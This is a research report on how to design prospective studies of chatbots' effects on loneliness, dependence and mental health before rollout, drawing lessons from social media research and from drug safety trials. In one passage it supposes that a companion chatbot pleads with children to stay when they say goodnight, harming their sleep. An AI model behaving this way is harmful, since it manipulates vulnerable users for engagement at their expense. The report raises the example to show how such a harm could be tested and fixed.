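# Designing prospective studies of chatbot social effects before wide rollout

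## What these studies look for, and what counts as before rollout

Many people who use chatbots for work or homework also talk to them about their lives, and some talk to them mainly for company. Researchers who study the social effects of chatbots want to know whether people who use them become more or less lonely, see more or less of others, get on better or worse with them, come to depend on the chatbot, or become more anxious or depressed. Some of these effects may well be good.

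A study that starts when a product already has hundreds of millions of users can at best describe harm that has already happened to them. This report considers whether researchers can find such harm earlier, before a product, feature or model version reaches most of its users. Social media research is the usual cautionary example. In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should fix that field's recurring flaws before the expected wave of studies on AI and young people.

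### Companions and assistants

A companion chatbot is one designed or mainly used for company, friendship, romance or emotional support, such as Replika or the characters on Character.AI. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, mostly does tasks and supplies information, though people also turn to it for support.

Among adults, that second use accounts for a small share of messages. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. The use may be more common among teenagers. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that more than 70% of American teens turn to AI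 chatbots for companionship.

A companion chatbot might take the place of a friend, while an assistant might less visibly replace some of the small requests that make up a good deal of ordinary contact. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe, for example, hasn't called a relative to ask for it.

### What researchers measure

Loneliness is a feeling, so researchers have to ask people about it. The usual questionnaire is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which has 20 questions in its full version, according to the questionnaire site SPARQtools. Shorter versions exist, and the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) recommends three of the questions for surveys of adults, plus a direct question about how often the person feels lonely.

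*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that used an eight-item version. Participants respond to statements such as "There is no one I can turn to" and "I feel left out" with never (1), rarely (2), sometimes (3) or often (4). Researchers reverse the scores on the two cheerful items, one of which is "I am an outgoing person". Someone who answers "sometimes" to everything therefore gets 3 on six items and 2 on the other two, an average of 2.75. Participants in this trial started at an average of 2.22.

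Contact with other people is measured separately from loneliness, because the number of friends a person has doesn't determine how lonely they feel. On the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale, participants report how many relatives they have seen or heard from in the past week, how many they could talk to about private matters, and how many they could call on for help, then answer the same questions about friends. These numbers probably change slowly, because few people gain or lose a confidant in a fortnight. Zhao and colleagues added short daily surveys on how many people each participant had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising. All of these measures rely on one person's account of how a relationship is going, with no report from the friend or spouse.

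Two very short questionnaires are common for measuring mental health. The PHQ-4 (Patient Health Questionnaire) measures how often two symptoms of anxiety and two of depression have bothered the person in the past two weeks, with scores from 0 to 12. *Psychological Distress Mediates the Relationship Between Perceived Social Isolation*, a study of American adults, uses the standard bands, in which 6 to 8 is moderate distress and 9 or more is severe. The WHO-5 measures well-being with five positive statements such as "I have felt calm and relaxed". WHO (2024) converts the answers to a score from 0 to 100 and gives a score below 50 as a suggested sign of poor well-being that calls for further assessment. Neither questionnaire provides a diagnosis or covers suicidal thoughts or delusions, so a study that used only these two could miss the worst outcomes.

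Dependence on the chatbot is the hardest of these outcomes to define. Fang and colleagues adapted a scale of emotional dependence on other people by inserting the word "chatbot", which produced items like "When the chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness". One item in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) concerns feeling less confident about decisions without the chatbot. An attachment scale used in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) measures whether the person wants the AI to express intimacy and commitment. A student who cannot write an email unaided and a widower who says goodnight to Replika could both count as dependent, on different scales, despite having little in common.

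The wording of the dependence items may also be too strong. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, even the participants who counted as dependent on AI disagreed, on average, with the items meant to detect dependence. On always needing chatbots to be available, they scored 2.5 out of 5, against 1 for the others. The item separates the two groups, so it can still show a change over time, but it cannot support a headline about the share of users who "are dependent", because that share depends on the researcher's cutoff.

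### How the studies work

In a prospective study, researchers choose their questions and measures, and take the first measurements, before the outcomes occur. In a retrospective study, they start from the outcome and look back. If researchers find lonely people in December and ask how much they talked to Replika in the spring, the study is retrospective and relies on memories that the loneliness may have affected. If they question a group of users in the spring and again in December, the study is prospective.

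That second design is also a cohort study, which measures the same people repeatedly without assigning them to anything. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice.

If a cohort study finds that heavy users are lonelier, the chatbot may have made them so, but lonely people may also be more likely to seek out a chatbot (reverse causation), or something else may have caused both (confounding). For example, a person who has just moved to a new city may have few friends nearby and more free evenings. Repeated measurement helps with reverse causation because it shows which change came first, but it does little about a confounder such as a recent move unless the study asks about it.

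A randomised trial deals with both problems by assigning participants to groups by chance. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had some participants chat with Replika and others play word games for three weeks. Random assignment should make recent movers and lonely people about equally common in each group, so a later difference between the groups should come from the chatbot. In a withdrawal trial, existing users stop using the product for a time. Zhao and colleagues had 625 ChatGPT users abstain from AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days.

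Randomisation guards against confounding only in comparisons between the randomly assigned groups. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text or voice, and to different topics of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum of five minutes. The finding that people who talked longer ended up lonelier is therefore open to the same doubts as a finding from a cohort study. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare voice with text but cannot show whether either is better than using no chatbot.

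Dropout can bias even a well-designed study. In a cohort of chatbot users, those whose lives have gone worst may be the least likely to answer the second survey, which would make the group seem better off than it is. Trials lose people too. Of the 2,539 people Fang and colleagues enrolled, 981 finished. Dropout can bias a trial's results when one group loses more people than the other. In the withdrawal trial, 85.9% of the long-abstinence group completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the comparison group. The trial understates the benefit of abstaining if the missing comparison users were unusually lonely, and overstates it if they were unusually content. Statistical corrections depend on assumptions about the people who stopped answering.

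Preregistration guards against presenting chance results as findings. If a new memory feature has no effect, a researcher who tests it against twenty unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, still has a 64% chance of at least one. Publishing the hypotheses, measures and analysis before seeing the data makes it obvious when someone has picked the one result that worked. Researchers may still change their plans, as Zhao and colleagues did when they switched to a different main statistical model, but readers can see and judge the change.

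Studies usually report results as an effect size in standard deviations (SD), which is the difference between groups divided by how much scores normally vary between people. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, one SD of loneliness was 0.77 points on the four-point scale. An effect of 0.1 SD, roughly what two weeks without AI produced in the withdrawal trial, would be about 0.08 points on that scale. That is the average change if six in ten people moved one of their eight answers by one step.

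Detecting small effects requires large studies. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect if researchers repeated the study many times. With *n* people in each of two groups, the range extends about 1.96 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations (SD) on either side. If a trial of a new voice mode with 250 people per group found an increase in loneliness of 0.10 SD, the interval would run from a decrease of 0.08 to an increase of 0.28, so the trial would not show whether the voice mode raises or lowers loneliness. With 5,000 people per group, the interval would run from an increase of 0.06 to an increase of 0.14. Measuring everyone's loneliness beforehand narrows the range, often by a lot, because earlier scores predict most of the variation in later ones.

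### Before rollout, when chatbots are already everywhere

It is largely too late to study the basic experience of typing to a chatbot before wide rollout. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in early 2025, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion for the company. Zhao and colleagues note that as non-users become scarce, trials that introduce people to AI for the first time become harder to run.

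Companies keep changing what they offer, though, and to whom. "Before rollout" can sensibly mean five things.

"Before rollout" can mean before a new feature, such as voice or a memory of past conversations, reaches most users. Phang and colleagues expected real-time speech to draw people into more emotional use, but they began studying it after OpenAI had released it. Even so, 69.6% of the participants in the accompanying trial had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. Most people may not try a feature until some time after its release, and a study done before then is still early enough to matter.

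"Before rollout" can mean before a new model version replaces the old one. Users may see the new version as the same product with a different manner, and in the survey by Phang and colleagues, users did seem sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality. The old version is an ideal comparison while it is still running, but a year-long trial may outlast the version it was designed to test.

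A new age group is a third case. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, for ages 13 to 17, in August 2026. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) notes that the company's 2025 studies with MIT excluded anyone who reported being under 18, so researchers could not assume the results applied to teenagers. Ortutay also reports that teenagers were already using ChatGPT. A study at launch could therefore have compared one version with another, but not teenagers who had used a chatbot with teenagers who had not.

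A study can also start before a chatbot reaches a new country. Meta released its agent Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in the UK in late November, according to *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026). Researchers could have taken baseline measurements in the UK during the roughly eleven weeks in between. Restrictions can arrive in stages too. *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default* (CNA, 2026) describes a change that will start in the United States and then go worldwide.

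Muse also fits the last case, a new kind of product. An agent carries out tasks, such as booking a holiday, that a chatbot would only discuss. Nobody has been using agents for years, so a clean comparison is possible, but researchers have to guess which effects to look for. For example, if someone stops arranging things with friends in person, a loneliness scale will not show the change until they miss it.

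### Three kinds of harm

Whether a study can catch a harm in time depends heavily on how the harm spreads across people.

Some harm would be common and mild. If a feature made everyone 0.1 SD lonelier, hardly anyone would notice it in themselves. But if loneliness follows a bell curve and the loneliest 6.7% of people count as severely lonely, the shift would raise that share to 8.1%, or 14 more people in every thousand. A randomised trial is a good way to detect this kind of harm, provided it has thousands of participants. Zhao and colleagues planned theirs to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more, which is fairly typical for a study of a few hundred people.

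Other harms would be rare and severe, such as a suicide, a psychotic episode or complete withdrawal from other people. If a chatbot caused one such case among every 10,000 users, a trial of 1,000 people would most likely see none, while a product with a billion users would cause 100,000. Averages would not reveal these cases. OpenAI makes a similar but milder point about emotional use, which is concentrated in so small a group that overall trends may not show it. To find rare harms, researchers need a very large number of users and a way to identify individual cases, through incident reports, medical records or the conversations themselves. Before release, they can mostly look for warning signs, for instance in how the chatbot answers a simulated user in crisis.

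The third kind of harm would appear only when most people use the product. If one student takes every question to a chatbot, classmates still come over to ask that student things. If almost everyone in the class does it, nobody comes over, and even a student who has never used the chatbot loses company. An ordinary trial cannot detect this because it changes the habits of scattered individuals but not those of their friends. A study has to compare whole groups, some with the product and some without. A school where every pupil gets it at once is probably about the smallest place where such harm could show.

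## Why social media research came too late

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread to other colleges, and admitted the general public in September 2006. The share of American adults who used social media rose from 5% in 2005 to 79% in 2019, according to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression* (2022). Good evidence about how this affected their mental health took much longer. In 2018, researchers ran what was then the largest randomised trial, and in 2020 they ran a far larger one. The main study of Facebook's arrival at colleges came out in 2022.

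### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Students needed an email address from a participating college to join the early Facebook, so each college's students got access on a particular date. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, worked out those dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed the colleges with access. They combined the dates with more than 430,000 answers to a health survey that American colleges had been giving students since before Facebook existed.

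Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes in distress rather than levels. Suppose average distress rises by 0.12 SD at colleges that get Facebook between two rounds of the survey, and by 0.04 SD at colleges whose access stays the same. The estimated effect of Facebook is the difference, 0.08 SD. The estimate is valid if distress would have changed by the same amount at both sets of colleges had the first set not gotten Facebook.

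That assumption needs defending because Facebook went first to more selective colleges, where students already had worse mental health. The comparison cancels out a constant gap between colleges, but not one that was already widening. Braghieri and colleagues therefore checked whether trends were diverging before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college, in the same round of the survey, who had had access to Facebook for different lengths of time.

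They found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 SD, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. By their conversion, this means that 27 students in every hundred had depression instead of 25. The harm grew with longer exposure over the two and a half years they could observe. It was also larger among students who lived off campus, which fits their explanation that Facebook made it easier for students to compare their social lives unfavourably with other people's.

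The survey had no question about social media, so Braghieri and colleagues could not tell who had an account and could only compare colleges with access to colleges without. This limitation matters less for a product that nearly everyone joined, and the comparison also usefully includes effects on students who never signed up.

The study's last survey answers date from spring 2008. The archived web pages it used were older, and economists already knew the basic method, so someone could probably have done a version of the study more than a decade earlier. By 2022, the product it described no longer existed. According to *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), the site those students joined had profiles and friend lists but no feed of content and no general photo sharing. The US Surgeon General's advisory on social media and young people nevertheless cites the study.

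### Paying people to leave

By 2018 Facebook had 2.3 billion monthly users, and researchers who wanted a randomised trial had to pay people to stop using it. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American users through Facebook advertisements and asked how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. About 61% named less than $102. The researchers paid a random selection of these people to deactivate and let the rest keep using Facebook.

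Leaving Facebook freed an hour a day on average. People spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, while they knew less about the news. Allcott and colleagues also estimated the effect on well-being from correlations alone, as in much of the earlier research, and got a far larger figure.

A second team, with some of the same members, ran a much bigger version before the 2020 US election, this time with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, studied 19,857 adult Facebook users and 15,585 adult Instagram users. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The others got $25 to stay off for the first week only, so the trial measures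 the effect of five extra weeks away.

Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Those who left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 SD better on the three questions combined, and those who left Instagram scored 0.041 SD better. Averaged over both platforms, this is equivalent to about four people in a hundred moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the team's preplanned correction for the trial's many other outcomes.

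Leaving Instagram produced an improvement of 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24, more than twice the improvement in any other group. The team had not planned this comparison, so the result is not firm, but it is a good reason to run another trial. It also matches what many people feared about Instagram.

The small averages do not measure the total effect of social media. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the trial mostly compared Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) also argues that a few weeks away may not reverse the effects of years of use, particularly when everyone else is still on the platform.

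The results on mood appeared as a working paper in April 2025, four and a half years after the election. They were something of a by-product, because the team had designed the trial mainly to study politics.

### The dispute over survey data

Trials like these are rare. The election team knew of only seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for a week or more, the first from 2016, while one 2022 review covered 226 correlational studies. Most of the argument about teenagers has therefore been about surveys in which they report how much they use social media and how they feel.

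Jonathan Haidt, the social psychologist who wrote *The Anxious Generation*, is the best-known advocate of the view that social media does substantial harm. *The Case Against Social Media* (2026), from After Babel, sets out his and his colleagues' argument. In a British survey of 10,904 fourteen-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. Among girls, the heavy users were 2.65 times as likely. Other studies followed teenagers over time and found that heavy use predicted later symptoms. Haidt and his colleagues also cite experiments, studies of regions that got fast internet earlier than others, and accounts from teenagers, parents and company employees. They think other researchers find small effects by combining things that should be analyzed separately, such as email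 and Instagram, or adults and teenage girls.

The psychologists Amy Orben, at Cambridge, and Andrew Przybylski, at Oxford, are among the researchers who find the evidence much weaker. Mansfield, Przybylski and colleagues examined 25 prominent reviews of research on young people. The links described in the reviews varied widely between studies and came mostly from surveys taken at a single moment. They were weaker in studies that took account of how the young people were doing at the start. Low mood probably also leads teenagers to use social media more, which would explain some of the correlation.

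Orben writes in Nature's *The fight to keep big tech in check* (2025) that researchers can identify some of social media's harms but cannot say that the platforms are the main reason children's mental health has got worse.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. Imagine 1,000 teenagers, of whom 100 are heavy users. If 20 of the heavy users are depressed (20%) and 90 of the others are (10%), heavy users are twice as likely to be depressed. Yet heavy use explains less than 1% of the variation in depression, because most depressed teenagers are not heavy users and most heavy users are not depressed. One researcher can call this link alarming and another can call it tiny, and neither is mistaken. Neither figure shows what would happen if the heavy users cut down.

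Following the same people over time doesn't settle that either. In the election trial, the team compared the estimates such methods would have given with the experimental result. The estimates were biased in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. This is a problem for both sides of the debate, because a biased correlation can hide harm as well as exaggerate it.

Official bodies have also disagreed. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared American reports from 2023 and 2024. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, concluded that the literature did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. They also concluded that it can both harm and help individual teenagers, and they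 warned against strict age limits. The Surgeon General wanted stronger age minimums, arguing that nobody had shown the platforms to be safe enough. Less than 1% of the sources appeared in both reports, even though they addressed the same question.

The two conclusions are compatible, though. If researchers have shown neither that a product harms teenagers nor that it is safe for them, what to do depends on who has the burden of proof. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also object to the National Academies' standard of proof. They read the report as implying that only formal experiments can establish a cause, and they think experiments on individuals are a poor guide to effects on a whole society.

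The trials make it fairly plausible that Facebook does modest harm to its adult users on average. More than twenty years after Facebook opened, the evidence is still much weaker on the question parents most want answered, the effect of heavy use on young girls, where Haidt's case is strongest. This is because it is impractical to assign children at random to years of social media, and the experiments Haidt cites mostly recruited young adults.

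### Waiting for proof

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for addicting and harming a young user. According to After Babel, the companies defended themselves in part by arguing that the research on teenagers' mental health is merely correlational. After Babel also describes Meta's own 2020 experiment, in which people who stopped using Facebook or Instagram for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Haidt and colleagues accuse Meta of trying to bury the experiment.

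In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, Orben and Matias (2025) describe how delays in research on these harms perpetuate themselves. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, companies release products to millions of people and leave much of the safety research to independent scientists, who have little money and limited access to data. Good causal evidence then arrives late or not at all. Without it, governments find it hard to regulate, so companies have little reason to pay for safety research on the next product. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell adds that some executives have allegedly refused to invest seriously in safety research until they see causal evidence, which they also decline to fund.

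Public funding for research comes late. Orben writes that she gets grants only once concern about a technology has become intense, and that collecting good data then takes years. A technology can spread widely in that time. TikTok had 17.7 million monthly users in the UK, 26% of the population, two years after its launch there.

Orben and Matias propose a standard they call minimum viable evidence. When a company has not provided adequate safety information about a product and nobody can produce it quickly, researchers and policymakers could start testing remedies with less evidence of harm. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts could set the threshold for evidence. It would drop further if the company obstructed independent research and did not disclose its own testing, which would give a company that wanted a higher threshold a reason to do the research.

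Suppose parents report that a companion chatbot pleads with their children to stay when they say goodnight, and that the children are sleeping badly. At present, researchers might spend two years showing that the pleading causes the lost sleep before anyone tries changing it. Under the proposal, the company could soon give a random half of its users a version that just says goodnight. If those users sleep better, researchers will have identified the harm and tested a remedy in the same trial. If they don't, the company will have lost very little.

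Orben and Matias want public registries where people can report harm. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes a related idea of theirs, a ranked list of possible harms that would be serious if they were real. Researchers would use the list to decide what to study first, but a harm's place on it would not count as confirmation. Harms would move up or down the list, or off it, as evidence came in.

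One objection is that governments have already acted on thin evidence about young people and technology, often with poor results. Mansfield and colleagues give several examples. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred under-16s from online gaming platforms between midnight and 6 a.m., and research suggested that the law had no effect. China limits under-18s to three hours of video games a week, and one study found no reduction in heavy play. American paediatricians used to recommend no more than two hours of screens a day for children over two, until a review found too little evidence for a specific limit. Bad rules also do harm. Age limits can push companies towards unproven age-checking technology, and a ban takes social media away from young people it helps, including some gay and transgender teenagers.

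Orben and Matias want to lower the threshold for testing a remedy, whereas a blanket ban skips the test. They think insisting on proof of harm first has held back the experiments that could show which remedies work. Consumer Reports adds that scientists could keep their usual high standards for questions that need a conclusive answer.

This is a good answer for trials, because a trial that lets some users leave a chat more easily is cheap and the company can undo it the next day. It is less reassuring about politics, because a minister who hears that the threshold has been met may well announce a ban, and nothing in the proposal prevents that. The lower threshold seems safest for small, reversible, randomised changes and much harder to defend for a law covering everyone under 16.

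### What to do differently with chatbots

Most social media studies had no baseline. Braghieri and colleagues had one by luck, because a survey with suitable questions had been running since 2000. But in 2008 the survey's owners revised it so heavily that later answers were hard to compare with earlier ones. The survey also didn't record who was on Facebook. For a new chatbot feature, researchers would need to measure loneliness and contact with friends before release, keep the wording of the questions the same afterwards, and ask about chatbot use.

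Screen time was a poor measure of what people were doing. Mansfield and colleagues criticise it because people estimate their own use badly and because the total combines different experiences, such as messaging a friend, watching videos and being bullied. Counting hours with a chatbot would have the same problem. A teenager who spends an hour a day on chemistry homework would be recorded the same way as one who spends it talking to an imaginary boyfriend.

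Researchers also ran out of non-users to compare with users. By September 2005 there were 86 Facebook accounts for every 100 undergraduates at the first hundred colleges to get access. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think it is now essentially impossible to find non-users who resemble the general population. People who don't use chatbots are becoming scarce too. Mansfield and colleagues cite a survey by the UK regulator Ofcom in which four in five teenagers, and two in five children aged 7 to 12, were already using generative AI. For most purposes, the unexposed group will have to be people who have a chatbot but do not yet have the feature being studied, and it will exist only as long as the company withholds that feature.

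The products also kept changing. Facebook had no news feed while it was spreading across colleges in 2004 and 2005, and Meta has reduced political content in its feeds since the 2020 trial. A year-long study of "ChatGPT" would have the same problem unless it recorded which version each person used and when. Findings about a particular behaviour, such as remembering past conversations or pleading with users to stay, are more likely to remain useful after the next update.

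Chatbots are easier to study than social media in one respect, because each conversation involves only one person. Someone who leaves Facebook loses touch with friends who are still there, and those friends lose part of their audience. Switching off one person's companion chatbot doesn't affect anyone else's, so a trial that randomly assigns individuals should measure the effects more cleanly, although friends may still notice if that person starts calling more often. The most likely harms are also different. The students at those colleges seem to have suffered from seeing how much fun other people were having, which a private chat doesn't show.

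Chatbot use is harder to observe from outside than social media use because it is more private. In the 2018 trial, Allcott and colleagues checked participants' public profiles to confirm that they had left Facebook. Chatbot users have no public profile, and their parents or friends may not know about the conversations.

Social media researchers have had to guess from hours of use what a teenager saw. Even the father of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl who died by suicide in 2017, had to wait years for companies to release data about her last months. A coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. A chatbot company usually has a written record of both sides of a conversation, so a researcher with access to it can read what the product told a user and on what date. If the user says she will ring her sister, the record will not show whether she did, so researchers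 still have to ask her.

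## What drug safety monitoring offers as a model

A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to test it on people first and show a regulator the results. Facebook didn't have to do this, and most chatbot companies don't either, so medicine is an obvious model for anyone who wants to find harm earlier.

Besides testing before sale, the system depends on pharmacovigilance, which means detecting and assessing harm from medicines, mostly after they reach the market. Regulators need it because trials miss some harms, and simple arithmetic shows which ones they are likely to miss.

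### How a medicine reaches the market

Drug developers start with laboratory and animal studies, which take 2 to 6.5 years, according to MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*. In the United States, they then send the results and a plan for human trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to allow the trials or put them on hold.

FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives typical sizes and lengths for drug trials in people. Phase I lasts several months and has 20 to 100 participants, who are usually healthy. Researchers learn how much of the drug the body tolerates and what its immediate effects are. Phase II lasts from several months to two years and has up to several hundred patients. That is too few to prove a benefit, but researchers learn more about side effects and how to design the next trials. Phase III lasts one to four years and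 has 300 to 3,000 patients. It tests whether the drug works and provides most of the safety data.

About 70% of drugs pass phase I, 33% of those pass phase II, and 25% to 30% of those pass phase III. So 6 or 7 of every hundred drugs that enter phase I pass all three.

In its guide, the FDA tells developers to have two large controlled trials before they apply for approval. But since 2017, novel drugs have most often been approved on the basis of one study, according to Kaplan (2026), *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*. Two senior FDA officials made a single trial the official default in February 2026. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, explain that the second trial guarded against lucky results. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial by luck in one trial, but only about a 6 in 10,000 chance of doing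 so in two (0.025 × 0.025). They think that knowing how a drug acts in the body now gives much of the same protection. The default may not last, because the agency's acting commissioner has since retreated from policies that Makary announced in journals, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*.

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug early based on a surrogate outcome, an early, easily measured marker that stands in for the outcome that matters. A cancer drug might be approved because it improves blood counts, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. This approval comes on the condition that the company then runs a confirmatory trial, as BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* describes.

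Phase IV studies take place after a drug is approved and typically include several thousand patients. Regulators also collect reports of adverse events, meaning any harm that occurs while a patient is using a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it.

### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was an arthritis painkiller that American and European regulators approved in 1999. Its main attraction was being gentler on the stomach than older painkillers.

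Merck tested that advantage in the VIGOR trial, which compared rofecoxib with an older drug, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach and bowel damage, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. But more patients had heart attacks on rofecoxib than on naproxen (0.5% against 0.1%, or about 20 patients against 4 if the groups were the same size).

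VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, as aspirin does. The researchers favoured the naproxen explanation. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that the FDA received the results in June 2000 and that rofecoxib's label carried a warning from April 2002. In September 2004, APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, provided a long enough comparison with a placebo to test the two explanations. *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS* reports that the risk of a heart attack was about twice as high with rofecoxib as with the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug that month.

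By then more than 80 million people had taken rofecoxib. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, cite an excess of 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients in APPROVe. That is one extra case for about every 63 people who took the drug, a figure called the number needed to harm. Moslemzadeh and colleagues multiply the excess by all 80 million users to get a possible 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. That is probably too high, because many people took rofecoxib only briefly. In the study's British medical records, the risk was clearly higher only among people who had taken it continuously for more than three months.

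They also asked how soon those records could have revealed the problem. One method showed it two years after the drug's launch and another after three, when in reality it took five. This is a good argument for monitoring medical records, but VIGOR had already produced the warning about a year after launch, and doctors lacked a comparison that could rule out the comforting explanation.

Researchers could make the same mistake with chatbots by comparing a new version only with the old one. If users of the new version end up lonelier, the company can say that the old version was unusually good for people, and without a third group the trial can't show whether that is true. A trial can also be too short to detect harm. A four-week trial of rofecoxib would probably have missed its effect on the heart, and the MIT and OpenAI trial of ChatGPT lasted four weeks.

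Heart attacks are also common in old people, so a doctor has little reason to blame a painkiller when an old patient has one. The British patients who had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure were 74 on average. Loneliness and depression are common at every age, so a friend or a GP is even less likely to suspect a chatbot when someone becomes lonely or depressed.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

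Rofecoxib's harm was fairly common. Trials have a different problem with rare harm, which is that they may see no cases at all.

Suppose each user has the same probability *p* of suffering some serious harm. The chance that *n* users all escape it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets this chance at a low value such as 5%:

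(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 2,000 people use a chatbot in a trial and none has a psychotic episode, the true rate could be as high as 3/2,000, or 1 in 667. That rate would mean 1.8 million episodes among the 1.2 billion people who use OpenAI's products each week.

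The calculation also assumes that the researchers would have noticed a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked before claiming there were no adverse events. A trial that uses only loneliness questionnaires could report no psychotic episodes even if several participants had one.

The rule of three is less useful when some people would suffer the harm anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a safety study that regulators required after an inhaled painkiller was approved. If none of 1,250 patients developed liver problems, the researchers could put the rate below 1 in 417. But they expected about 16 of them to have liver problems for other reasons, so they added a comparison group. A chatbot study would also need a comparison group, because people become suicidal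 without chatbots too.

Comparing two groups takes far more people. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 people would have a mental health emergency in a given year, and a chatbot raises this to 2 in 1,000. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (its power). They add up to 2.8, which is 7.84 when squared. The square bracket is 0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998 = 0.002995. Dividing that by the squared difference, 0.000001, gives 2,995, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 23,500 people in each group.

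Researchers need 47,000 people, split between two groups, to detect a doubling from 1 to 2 emergencies per 1,000 people because the emergencies are so rare. They would expect only about 24 in one group and 47 in the other, and chance alone could easily move the gap between those numbers by about 8 in either direction. With 2,000 people in each group, they would expect 2 emergencies against 4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If the harm were ten times rarer, rising from 1 to 2 in 10,000, they would need about 235,000 people in each group.

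A drug company could hardly run a trial of 47,000 people before approval. A large chatbot company could easily find that many participants, since 47,000 is about 4 in every 100,000 of OpenAI's weekly users. It would have more trouble finding out which participants had been hospitalized.

### The same stages for a chatbot

Each stage of drug testing has a rough equivalent for a new chatbot feature, such as a voice that sounds affectionate.

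| Stage | For a medicine | For a chatbot feature |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Tests on cells and animals look for poisonous effects | Programs that play the part of users, some of them in crisis, talk to the chatbot, and researchers read its replies |
| Phase I | 20 to 100 people help to establish a tolerable dose | A few dozen informed adults use the feature for some weeks while researchers check on them often |
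| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients help to show side effects and shape the next trial | A few hundred people, many of them lonely or low, show which measures change and who seems at risk |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 patients take the drug or a comparison treatment | Thousands of users get the feature or the current version at random, for months |
| Approval with conditions | The regulator limits who gets the drug or requires further trials | The company releases the feature to adults only, say, and has to finish a longer study |
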